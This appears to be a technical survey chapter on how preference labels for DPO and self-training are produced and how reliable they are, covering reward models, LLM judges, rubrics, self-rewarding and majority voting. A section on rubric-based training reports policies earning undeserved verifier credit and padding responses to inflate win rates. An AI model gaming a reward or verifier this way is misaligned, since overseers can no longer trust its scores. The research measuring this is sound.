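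Style also affects the scores that scalar models give. RM-Bench tests this by varying how elaborate the correct and incorrect responses look. On its hard set, where style favours the wrong response, ArmoRM was right 55.8% of the time and a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2024 only 42.1%, which is below chance. The Skywork model scored 88.9% when style favoured the correct response. It belongs to the same series as the larger reward model in eva's comparison, so some of the small gain there could reflect a shared bias toward polished responses. The newer 8-billion-parameter model reached 86.5% on the hard set.

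### Prompted judges and judges that reason first

A general language model can label pairs without further training. The developer can show it one response at a time and ask for a score, or show it several and ask for the best. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) includes a scoring prompt that tells the judge to work out the answer itself before rating the response from 1 to 5. The judges in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) instead pick the best of four shuffled responses. One such call takes less compute than scoring all four, but it identifies only the best response, and DPO also needs a worse one to pair with it.

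Judges often favour a response because of its position. Suppose a judge picks the first response on 10% of pairs regardless of content. If the order is random, half of those picks are right, so the bias adds random errors to 5% of labels, or 1,000 in the running example. Judging each pair again with the order reversed doubles the number of calls, but the two verdicts will conflict on all 2,000 affected pairs, so the developer can drop them. Liu and colleagues randomized the order, sampled several verdicts from each judge and combined the results across different models.

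Neither remedy removes a judge's preference for longer responses or for its own style. Swapping the responses doesn't change which one is longer. Malik and colleagues cite a study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng whose title states that language-model evaluators recognize and favour their own generations. In a loop like eva, the policy writes both responses, so a judge from the same model family can't favour one over the other based on which model wrote it. But it may still favour whichever response is closer to what it would have written.

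Some judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, either because developers trained them to evaluate this way or because they are general reasoning models. Liu and colleagues collected the percentage accuracies below. JudgeBench consists of difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

| Labeller | Type | Human preferences | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
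|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | scalar | 60.6 | 66.5 | 69.2 | 59.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | scalar | 77.3 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o | prompted judge | 67.7 | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | prompted judge | 67.3 | 64.7 | 74.5 | 64.8 |
| J1-Llama-70B | trained to reason | 66.3 | – | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | reasoning model | – | – | – | 86.2 |

Reasoning helps most when the judge can work out the answer, because more thinking does not supply a fact that the judge never learned. On JudgeBench, o3-mini's accuracy rose from 74.8% at low reasoning effort to 86.2% at high effort, with a perfect score on coding pairs. On knowledge pairs it rose only from 63.0% to 67.5%, well below the small Skywork model's 76.6%.

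Taking the majority of a judge's repeated verdicts helps little. With J1-Llama-70B, using 32 verdicts per pair raised accuracy on a test of objective correctness only from 72.9% to 73.7%, which implies that its errors were mostly systematic.

The prompted judges in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models probably do better. Malik and colleagues tested some newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 79.5% on RewardBench 2, below the Skywork model's 84.1%. But Gemini scored higher than Skywork on mathematics (89.8% to 77.6%) and lower at spotting answers that strayed from the question (80.5% to 98.4%). A developer whose generator drifts towards mathematics, as eva's did, might reasonably choose a reasoning judge even if a scalar model has the higher average.

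The judge's drawback is that it has to write text for each verdict, which the scalar model does not. If each verdict takes 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), labelling 20,000 pairs in both orders takes 80 million tokens per round.

### Rubrics written for each prompt

A rubric replaces the overall verdict with a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt. A model writes the list, then a judge, here called a verifier, checks each response against it. When every criterion $k$ describes something desirable and has weight $w_k$, the score is

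$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier finds that the response meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. The response with the higher score wins the label.

Suppose a prompt asks for a walking tour for elderly visitors, and its rubric gives 5 points for step-free paths, 3 for planned rest stops and 2 for opening hours. Response A covers the paths and opening hours and scores 0.7. Response B covers the paths and rest stops and scores 0.8, so the label prefers B. But if A mentions a café on the route and the verifier counts that as a rest stop, A scores 1.0 and the label prefers A instead.

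The number of calls depends on whether the verifier checks a response's criteria together or separately. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), one call checks all the criteria for a response, so a prompt with six responses needs seven calls, including the one that writes the rubric. That makes 140,000 calls for 20,000 prompts. Checking five criteria separately would take 620,000.

The hard part of judging responses to a generated prompt is writing the rubric. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs that are difficult to judge, many because the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. Ordinary reward models and judges scored 40% to 50%. Judges that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%, and rubrics written by people raised accuracy by a further 27 points. The benchmark selects for misleading pairs, so these scores don't estimate accuracy on an ordinary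 batch. The 27-point gap is more informative because the same judges used both kinds of rubric. Automatically generating more criteria did little to close it. Models could check explicit instructions but often missed unstated ones, such as avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to grandparents.

Rubrics can be written with or without seeing the responses. The annotators for RubricBench saw only the instruction, so that their criteria could not favour a particular response. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the model that writes the rubric the responses as well. This may help the model find criteria that separate them, but it also lets a polished wrong response influence the criteria the verifier will use to judge it.

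Verifiers make one kind of error more often than the other. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several verifiers with the majority verdict of three stronger models. On science questions, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 75.8% of criteria, gave undeserved credit on 19.8%, and withheld deserved credit on 4.4%. GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run, agreed on 92.1%. The panel can also be wrong, though its members matched human graders about as well as human graders match one another.

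These figures describe responses from before training. Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against each verifier and examined the criteria that the verifier newly credited the policy with satisfying. With GPT-4o-mini as verifier on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at the start of training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Before training, the weaker verifier had agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria, which was little indication that most of its new credits would later be wrong. They used reinforcement learning on existing prompts, so the exact shares may not carry over to DPO on generated ones. But DPO pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, which also selects responses that received undeserved credit.

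An accurate verifier can still apply an incomplete rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that after training with the stronger verifier, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without rubrics preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of particular content, so a policy could score well by making more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues found that completeness improved while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. Their evidence for the cause is correlational, and the judges without rubrics have their own biases. But those judges marked down the longer responses, the opposite of the usual length bias, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

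### From benchmark accuracy to a trained policy

A high benchmark score does not guarantee good training labels. ArmoRM scored 90.4% on the original RewardBench but only 60.6% on human preferences. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies after training.

Malik and colleagues tested how well scores on their newer benchmark predict a reward model's usefulness in practice. When 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 responses, a model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its choices. The link was much weaker when 17 of the models supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. Models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies if they shared the policy's base model and had trained on similar prompts. If either condition failed, the policies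 were much worse, even when the reward model had a top score.

Generated prompts may violate the second condition, because the generator can move away from the reward model's training prompts in any round. The first condition may matter less for preference pairs. For example, eva improved on Arena-Hard even though its policy was built on Gemma and its reward model, ArmoRM, on Llama 3. One possible reason is that DPO uses only the order of the scores, while the reinforcement learning that Malik and colleagues tested also uses their size.

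Accurate labels don't make up for unsuitable prompts. Sun and colleagues labeled responses with a 340-billion-parameter gold reward model, so the labels agreed with the target by construction. When tested on real users' prompts, models trained on synthetic prompts still earned lower rewards than models trained on prompts from other real users. This doesn't contradict eva, which rewrites existing prompts and chooses them to suit the current policy. But a developer who sees weak results should check the prompts before paying for a better judge.

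In mathematics, a reward model's labels can be compared directly with known answers. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, sampled eight responses per problem from a 7-billion-parameter model and built DPO pairs in several ways. Pairs based on known answers raised average accuracy on four tests from 56.7% to 63.0%. Pairs from a reward model that scored whole responses gave 62.2%, and pairs from one that scored each step and rated a response by its weakest step gave 62.8%. The reward models did almost as well as the known answers, but they had trained on responses to problems from the same collections, with labels filtered against those answers. Newly generated prompts lack such answers, so the comparison only shows how well a reward model can label prompts close to its training data. The loss could be much larger on prompts further away.

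## Taking labels from the model being trained

Several methods use the policy itself as the labeller, so each training round also updates the labeller. This removes the need for a separate model but adds no new information about people's preferences. Any such information in the labels has to come from pretraining or earlier human labels.

### Grading its own responses

In the self-rewarding loop, the policy gives a response one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It learned to score responses partly from human rankings. Yuan and colleagues took ranked responses from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and had their fine-tuned model write a justification and a score for each. They kept only the outputs whose scores ranked the responses in the same order as the human rankings. After some resampling, this left 1,630 training examples.

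Training on these examples raised the model's agreement with people on held-out pairs from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-labelling raised it to 80.4% and then 81.7%. The human rankings therefore added 13.6 points and the self-labelling 3.0, some of which could be chance because the test set came from only 541 examples. The wording of the grading prompt had an even larger effect. With a different five-point prompt, the model's agreement before this training was only 26.6%, compared with 65.1%.

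The judge that labelled the last round agreed with a person's choice 80.4% of the time. At that rate, its labels would disagree with a person's choice on 3,920 of the running example's 20,000 pairs.

The policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% to 20.4% over the two rounds. The researchers themselves also compared responses to 50 prompts, without knowing which model wrote them, and favoured the later policies. But average response length rose from 1,092 to 2,552, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

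*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller gains from the same method with Mistral-7B, a model a tenth the size. The length-controlled win rate rose from 10.7% to 12.6% in the first round but fell back to 10.7% after the third. With a stronger starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, the raw win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, but the length-controlled rate peaked at 26.7% after one round and then fell to 24.0%. Average response length nearly doubled, so padding probably accounts for much of the rise in the raw win rate.

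### Reusing the reward from an earlier DPO round

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, label new responses with the implicit reward that DPO training leaves in a policy. Their method, DICE, starts from a policy that has already had one DPO round on labelled pairs. Each new round $t$ has four steps:

1. The latest policy, $\pi_{t-1}$, samples 16 responses to each prompt.
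2. Each response receives the score
$$\hat r_t(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)} - \alpha|y|,$$
where $|y|$ is its length in characters and $\alpha$ sets the length penalty. In the first round, $\pi_{t-2}$ is the model from before the original DPO training.
3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form a pair.
4. DPO trains the policy on a mixture of these pairs and the original labelled ones, half of each in the best-performing version.

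The implicit reward measures how much DPO has changed a response's probability, not how probable the response is. Suppose training on labelled pairs triples the probability of response A, from $10^{-40}$ to $3\times10^{-40}$, and leaves response B at $10^{-38}$. The policy is still about 33 times as likely to produce B, but without a length penalty the implicit reward is higher for A.

On 500 pairs of the policy's own responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's choice 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a scalar reward model trained on the same preference data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 pairs. GPT-4o has its own biases as a judge, and each figure has a standard error of about 2 points. Still, the result suggests that the implicit reward is a reasonable choice for a developer with little preference data. Chen and colleagues note that scalar models generally do better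 when preference data are abundant. At 69.8% agreement, about 6,000 of the running example's 20,000 labels would disagree with GPT-4o.

Two rounds of DICE raised the length-controlled win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy from 18.2% to 27.6%. Prompting the same policy to judge its own responses gave only 21.8%. Most of the first-round gain depended on the length penalty. Without it, winning responses averaged 1,031 characters more than losing ones. For a 7-billion-parameter policy that started at 12.7%, one round of training on self-labelled pairs raised the win rate to 13.3% without the penalty and 18.9% with it. Mixing in the original labelled pairs raised this only to 19.0%.

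Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds. One likely reason follows from the exact solution to the KL-regularized objective. Leave out the length penalty and the old labelled data, and suppose that the new labels follow Bradley–Terry probabilities under the implicit reward. With unlimited data and perfect training, the next policy is

$$\pi_t \;\propto\; \pi_{t-1}\exp(\hat r_t/\beta) \;=\; \pi_{t-1}\cdot\frac{\pi_{t-1}}{\pi_{t-2}} \;=\; \pi_{t-2}\exp(2\hat r_t/\beta).$$

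This is the policy that the old reward would have produced with half the $\beta$. The round repeats the previous change and adds no information about which responses people prefer. It can still help because it trains on the current policy's own responses, which may be rare in the original data. The length penalty also corrects a known bias that the policy would not have corrected.

### Spreading a small set of labels

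Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, start with far fewer labels. Their method, SPA, first trains a policy with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, or 3.3% of the dataset's 60,000. Three rounds then use 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 of its remaining prompts without their labels. For each prompt, the current policy samples two responses, and the method computes

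$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y_2\mid x)}\right).$$

If $p$ exceeds one half, $y_1$ is labelled as the preferred response. The initial model $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ stays in the denominator throughout, so the score includes every change since the start, including what the policy learned from the 2,000 labelled pairs. DICE, by contrast, measures only the latest change. After its first round, it relies on the replayed data and on whatever that round preserved to retain the original preferences.

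A pair with $p=0.51$ gets the same label as one with $p=0.99$. SPA therefore looks for the least confident pairs during training and softens their labels. For a flagged pair, the loss becomes

$$-(1-\alpha)\log p_\theta(y_w\succ y_l\mid x) - \alpha\log p_\theta(y_l\succ y_w\mid x),$$

where $\alpha$ is now the weight on the opposite label and $p_\theta$ is the preference probability under the policy in training. To decide which pairs to flag, SPA extrapolates from the reference policy through the current one, which approximates a policy trained with a weaker KL penalty. This is meant to find errors that the current policy would miss. But the extrapolation uses only those two policies, so it can flag a hesitant mistake more easily than a confident one.

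With Mistral-7B, SPA raised the length-controlled win rate from 7.6% to 15.4%. The raw win rate rose by 16.4 points, about twice as much, which suggests that part of the raw gain came from longer responses. Kim and colleagues report that SPA also beat labels from a prompted judge and from PairRM, a pairwise reward model.

SPA and DICE both took their prompts from the dataset that supplied their labelled pairs, and neither had to label newly written prompts. Their results therefore show only that preferences can generalize to similar prompts. In the running example, a developer could use the 400 human-checked pairs as a small seed set, but would then need other pairs to measure the labels' accuracy without bias.

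### Checking one internal reward against another

A model trained by self-rewarding can compare two responses either by judging them when prompted or through its implicit reward. In Zhou and colleagues' Mistral-7B experiment, the two methods disagreed on 49.5% of new pairs in the first round, 50.3% in the second and 52.5% in the third.

This is about what coin flips would produce. If the judge is right on a share $a$ of pairs, the implicit reward on a share $b$, and their errors are independent, they agree on a share

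$$ab+(1-a)(1-b) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(2a-1)(2b-1).$$

Agreement of 50% therefore means at least one of them is no better than chance. Shared errors can't explain the low figure, because they would raise agreement above what the formula predicts. On RewardBench, the Mistral-7B judge was right only about half the time.

Zhou and colleagues' fix, SCIR, trains the two rewards to agree. It calculates the judge's preference from the probability of the judge's verdict, averaged over two prompt templates and both response orders. When either reward is more than 70% confident, an extra loss pulls the other towards it. DPO then trains only on pairs where both rewards currently rank the same response higher.

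After three rounds of SCIR, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. Using an external 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model raised a similar starting policy only to 15.9%. This does not show that self-labelling is more accurate in general, because the methods also selected pairs differently and SCIR updated its labels during each round. Repeating the third round without the agreement loss gave 22.7%, and repeating it without selecting agreed pairs gave 22.4%, both well above the 18.5% at the start of that round.

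Keeping only the pairs on which two internal rewards agree works well when their errors are independent. Suppose one reward is right on 80% of the 20,000 pairs in the running example and the other on 70%. They agree on 12,400 pairs, and only 1,200 of those labels are wrong. The better reward alone would mislabel 4,000 of the 20,000. But if both rewards favour longer responses, the selection keeps the errors that this bias causes. Training the rewards to agree also makes their agreement weaker evidence, because it can pass one reward's mistakes to the other. Results on RewardBench are somewhat reassuring. Accuracy was higher on pairs where the two rewards agreed, and with Mistral-7B-Instruct it improved over SCIR's rounds, while it declined under ordinary self-rewarding.

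### Using the most common answer as the key

When responses end in a short answer, majority voting can supply the preference labels. A response with the most common answer is preferred over one with a different answer. R-Zero uses this rule on questions that a model writes itself. *LongZero* (2026) describes its two roles as a challenger and a solver that evolve together, in contrast to Absolute Zero, which runs code to check answers. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver.

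*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) calls R-Zero ungrounded because the model supplies both the questions and the answers. Its variant, R-Few, shows the challenger human-written examples and adds human tasks to the training pool, then keeps tasks of medium difficulty. The policy can still learn from these tasks, but voting on them is risky, as the high share of wrong votes on Tempo-Zero's questions showed.

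Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong vote. The model may favour the wrong answer, or it may favour the right one but produce an unrepresentative sample. For a question with two possible answers, let $\rho$ be the chance that one sample is correct and $m$ the number of samples. The chance that the vote differs from the model's favoured answer is at most

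$$\exp\!\big(-2m(\rho-\tfrac12)^2\big).$$

More samples make this chance small, but they make the vote more accurate only if $\rho$ exceeds one half. With $\rho=0.6$, the majority is wrong 27% of the time with nine samples and about 12% with 33. With $\rho=0.4$, the same increase raises the error rate from 73% to about 88%. As samples increase, the share of wrong labels in a batch approaches the share of prompts on which the model favours the wrong answer. Adding more samples per prompt or more training pairs will not reduce that share.

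A vote of 30 to 3 looks equally reliable whether the 30 are right or wrong. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) lists several refinements, including weighted votes and checks that the answer stays the same when the question changes form. These can expose some fragile majorities, but they will miss a misconception that produces the same wrong answer in both forms.

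Label quality does not have to decline over repeated rounds. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that the model's own labels became more accurate over three rounds while the selected questions became harder. But the model was trained on a selected subset, so the result does not show that voting would label a whole generated batch equally well.

### What the self-rewarding guarantee proves

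Fu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why self-rewarding works. In their model, the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy:

$$r_t(x,y)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x).$$

Using the model's own log-probability for a response as the reward requires no judging prompt and no labelled seed data. With this reward, the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective is $\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$. When $\beta=1$, each round squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If three responses start with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, they move to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after one round and to 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 after two. This helps if the first response is correct, but if the second is correct, its probability has fallen from 0.30 to 0.11.

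Real training has finite data, and the theory is about how reliably it achieves this sharpening. Write $y_t^*(x)$ for the policy's most likely response to a prompt. The policy condition number is

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

The value of $\kappa$ is 2 if the most likely response always has probability one half, and it grows quickly with response length. If the most likely response has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9 given the tokens before it, the whole response has probability $0.9^{100}$ and $\kappa$ is about 38,000.

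A single update fails, in Fu and colleagues' terms, when the new policy gives its own favourite response a probability of at most one half. They prove that hard cases exist in which any algorithm using $n$ samples fails on a share of prompts of at least the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $\kappa_0$ is the starting policy's condition number and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that training can choose from. With $\kappa_0$ at 38,000 and the running example's 20,000 pairs, the fraction already exceeds one, so in the worst case one round cannot be relied on to sharpen the policy.

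For $T$ rounds, the result is an upper bound. It concerns the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its favourite response a probability of at most $1-\delta$. With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that share is no more than

$$\frac{S+F_T}{\gamma\delta}, \qquad S=\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}, \qquad F_T=\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

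Here $\delta$ sets how confident the final policy must be, $c$ is the lowest probability of the favourite response on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up. The term $F_T$, which depends on the starting policy through $\kappa_0$, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, while $S$ stays the same. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model.

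Their definitions support a much weaker conclusion. The minimum $c$ includes the starting policy, so $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$, and the term that fades is never larger than the one that remains. Going from one round to infinitely many can therefore at most halve the bound. The starting model also still affects the bound through $c$. If $c$ is as low as in the 100-token example, $1/\sqrt{nc}$ is 1.4 with 20,000 pairs, which is too large to constrain a probability. For short answers with $c=0.1$, it is 0.02, which can give a useful bound if $\gamma$ is not too small.

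Even a tight bound would not limit the suboptimality gap, because its target is the policy's own most likely response and it includes neither the ground-truth reward nor any human preference. A policy that gives the same useless reply to every prompt satisfies the guarantee perfectly, with $\kappa=1$. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external true preference. To draw a conclusion about quality from the result, one must also assume that the most likely response is usually a good one.

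That assumption may be reasonable for some reasoning tasks. Fu and colleagues cite work in which log-probability rewards outperformed trained reward models on such tasks. But their theory does not cover the method used by Yuan and colleagues, who trained a policy on human rankings and then had it write explicit grades. It therefore can't explain why those grades agreed with human judgments.

The most likely response can also differ from the most common answer. Suppose one wrong response has probability 0.10, while a thousand differently worded correct responses have a total probability of 0.60. A log-probability reward is higher for the wrong response, but in a vote the correct responses count together, so their answer wins.

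### Training on votes, with and without success

Wang and colleagues trained five small open models on the questions from six tests, without using the answers. The table gives accuracy before and after training on majority votes with TTRL, an existing method. AMC and AIME25 are mathematics competitions, and the MMLU-Pro column covers only that test's mathematics questions. "Collapsed" marks runs in which training broke down before the end.

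| Model | AMC | MMLU-Pro maths | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.0 → 33.6 | 39.5 → 10.9 | 0.8 → collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.3 → 44.8 | 53.6 → 46.0 | 2.4 → 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1 → 52.7 | 72.4 → 76.1 | 6.1 → 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 46.8 → 53.7 | 55.2 → 65.9 | 8.0 → 15.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.5 → 29.9 | 43.5 → collapsed | 0.3 → collapsed |

Across all 30 combinations of model and test, voting improved accuracy in 23, reduced it in four and collapsed in three. Average accuracy before training poorly predicts the outcome. The smallest general model improved on AMC from 22.0%, but on MMLU-Pro it fell from 39.5% to 10.9%. A correct answer with a low probability can still win the vote if the wrong answers are scattered, and a model can do fairly well on average while favouring the wrong answer on many questions.

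The 1.5-billion-parameter general model collapsed on AIME25 with all four methods that Wang and colleagues tried. At the start it gave almost no correct answers for training to reinforce. A model of the same size trained for mathematics nearly doubled its accuracy on the same questions, so size alone does not explain the collapse.

Sharpening may have gone so far in the 3-billion-parameter model that it gave the same answer every time it was asked a given question. Its final 3.3% on AIME25 is an average over 32 samples per question, and it equals one correct question out of 30. The model would get that score if its answer to each question never varied and it got only one question right.

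The comparison included RENT, which rewards the model's confidence without counting votes and so comes closer to the reward in Fu and colleagues' theory. RENT improved accuracy in seven of the 30 combinations, reduced it in 12 and collapsed in 11. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that greater confidence generally brings better answers, although RENT differs from their algorithm.

Wang and colleagues' method makes smaller updates when the vote is close. On MMLU-Pro mathematics, it raised the smallest general model's score from 39.5% to 45.3%, whereas ordinary voting reduced it to 10.9%. It still collapsed on AIME25 with two models. They acknowledge that the method addresses only unstable votes, since a model can also favour a wrong answer decisively, and this can't be detected from its samples alone.

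### When sharpening is worth having

Self-labelling can raise accuracy without teaching the model anything new. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 questions. On 600, the model gives the correct answer 55% of the time. On the other 400, it gives the correct answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Its average accuracy is 41%. If training makes it always give its most common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 60%, which benefits users who see one response.

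On the 400 questions where it favours the wrong answer, however, accuracy falls from 20% to zero. Before training, eight samples had an 83% chance of including a correct answer to such a question. After training, they never include one, so a better labeller introduced in a later round has no correct response to reward. If 300 questions were of the easier kind and 700 of the harder, average accuracy would barely change, falling from 30.5% to 30%, so no gain in average accuracy would offset the loss of correct samples.

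Wang and colleagues observed a similar pattern on AMC. After training, the mathematics model solved most of the problems that its initial votes had solved, and occasionally others. A developer can estimate the likely gain before training by checking how often the majority answer is right on a small set of questions with known answers. If it is right much more often than a single sample, self-labelling has room to improve the model.

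Open-ended prompts have no final answers to count, so the check has to use human preferences. The developer should compare the self-made labels with human choices separately for each kind of prompt and for pairs where the longer response is worse. Where agreement is well above one half, the labels can extend the model's learned preferences to new prompts. Where it is near or below one half, the pairs need an outside labeller, because more rounds of self-labelling will only strengthen the policy's existing preferences.

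## Taking labels from how the responses were produced

A developer can also label a pair without scoring either response. They produce one response under better conditions than the other, for example by letting the model revise it, and label that one as preferred. Because the label doesn't depend on a judgment of quality, it can be right even on pairs that every available judge would rank wrongly.

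Such a label relies on an average difference, though, and can be wrong for individual pairs. Suppose a stronger model answers 60% of questions correctly, a weaker one answers 40% correctly, and their errors are independent. The stronger model alone is right on 36% of questions, and the weaker model alone on 16%. A rule that always prefers the stronger model therefore has a flip rate of 0.16/0.52, or 31%, on pairs with one right and one wrong answer.

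### Revisions, stronger models and hints

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, use revision to label newly generated prompts. Their method, SynPO, starts from 18,000 prompts with answers by GPT-4 Turbo. Each round has four steps:

1. A prompt writer, fine-tuned from the same model as the policy, turns sets of three keywords from web text into 50,000 new prompts.
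2. The current policy answers them.
3. An improver rewrites the answers. It is the initial model, fine-tuned to turn the policy's answers to the 18,000 seed prompts into GPT-4 Turbo's.
4. The rewritten answer becomes the preferred response, and the initial model's answer to the same prompt becomes the rejected one.

The rejected response is therefore not the draft that the improver rewrote. From the second round on, the preferred response benefits from earlier training as well as revision.

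SynPO also uses a reward model, but only to filter out pairs in which the rewritten answer doesn't score much higher than the other. The filter was PairRM for a Mistral policy and ArmoRM for a Llama 3 policy. After four rounds, accuracy on GSM8K had fallen from 34.7% to 31.1% for Mistral and risen from 51.9% to 55.7% for Llama 3. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to ArmoRM's better filtering, though the two policies differ in other ways.

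SynPO raised the Llama 3 policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 5.4% to 32.1%. When ArmoRM instead picked the best and worst of five sampled responses, the rate reached only 14.2%, but that method did not use GPT-4 Turbo's answers, which help on their own. Fine-tuning on the 18,000 seed answers gave 20.1%, and preference training on the same seed data raised this to 24.6%, so the generated prompts and repeated rounds added about 7.5 points. Some of SynPO's gain may also reflect AlpacaEval's use of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, since it may favour answers that resemble its own.

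*SGPO* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to be both policy and improver. GPT-4 Turbo produces the training examples by rewriting the initial policy's responses with access to a reference answer. It is instructed to stay close to the original wording and not to exceed the reference in quality. As judge, GPT-4 Turbo preferred its own rewrites to the originals 87.0% of the time on one dataset and 86.5% on another.

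Those figures imply a flip rate of about 13%, but they are for GPT-4 Turbo's rewrites, not the pairs the trained improver makes later. The improver also sees a reference answer when it makes those pairs, and a newly generated prompt has none. A developer could run the improver without a reference, which is how it was trained, but would have to measure the accuracy of those labels separately.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) argues that preference training can succeed even when both responses are weak, because the model learns from the difference between them. One way to create that difference is to take the preferred response from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. This method fits the DPO loss, which depends on the margin between the two responses. It also makes labels easy to produce, since two small models can answer any prompt. But the policy may learn mainly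 a difference in length.

In G-Zero (2026), as described in *J-Zero*, a challenger model writes hints along with its tasks. The method builds DPO pairs from the solver's responses, preferring a response written with the hint to one written without it. The label is reliable only if the hint is sound, and the challenger that writes it starts as a copy of the solver. In J-Zero's comparison, G-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on open-ended tasks only from 9.6 to 10.9, and its scores declined after the second round.

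### How J-Zero trains its judge

J-Zero uses production labels to train a judge, which then rewards the policy. The challenger and the solver start as copies of one base model, Qwen3 with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The judge is a separate scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters. Each round has three stages:

1. **Challenger.** It writes tasks and earns $\max(0,\,1-\bar r-r_{\mathrm{rep}})$ for each well-formed one. Here $\bar r$ is the judge's average score, between 0 and 1, for the solver's responses, and $r_{\mathrm{rep}}$ is a penalty for near-duplicate tasks. The challenger therefore learns to write tasks that the solver answers badly.
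2. **Solver.** It trains by reinforcement learning to raise the judge's score, on the tasks where its responses vary most in score.
3. **Judge.** It trains on pairs of responses to held-out tasks, with labels that do not depend on its own scores.

The judge trains on two kinds of pairs. In the first, the solver and the challenger answer the same task with the same instructions, and the solver's answer is labeled as preferred. The solver has been trained to answer tasks, while the challenger has been trained only to write them.

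In the second, the challenger splits a task into three to five subtasks. For a family trip to Paris, these might cover transport, hotels, daily activities and restaurants. The solver answers each subtask, and the challenger merges the answers into one response. This merged response is labeled as preferred over the answer the solver gives when it attempts the whole task at once. Solver-over-challenger pairs give the judge examples of responses below the solver's usual level, and these decomposition pairs are meant to add examples above it.

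The judge continues from the previous round's weights and minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(J(x,y^+)-J(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $J$ is its raw score, $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. Eight training steps with batches of 64 come to about 512 pairs per round, half of each kind. A wrong label therefore affects the solver only through the judge's scores, whereas in SynPO it goes directly into the policy's training data.

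The judge could reduce this loss just by recognizing which model wrote a response or whether the response came from merged parts. Its RM-Bench results suggest it learned more than that. Over ten rounds, its accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on the hard set, where style is misleading, and fell from 97.4% to 96.7% on the easy set.

### Flip rates in J-Zero's audit

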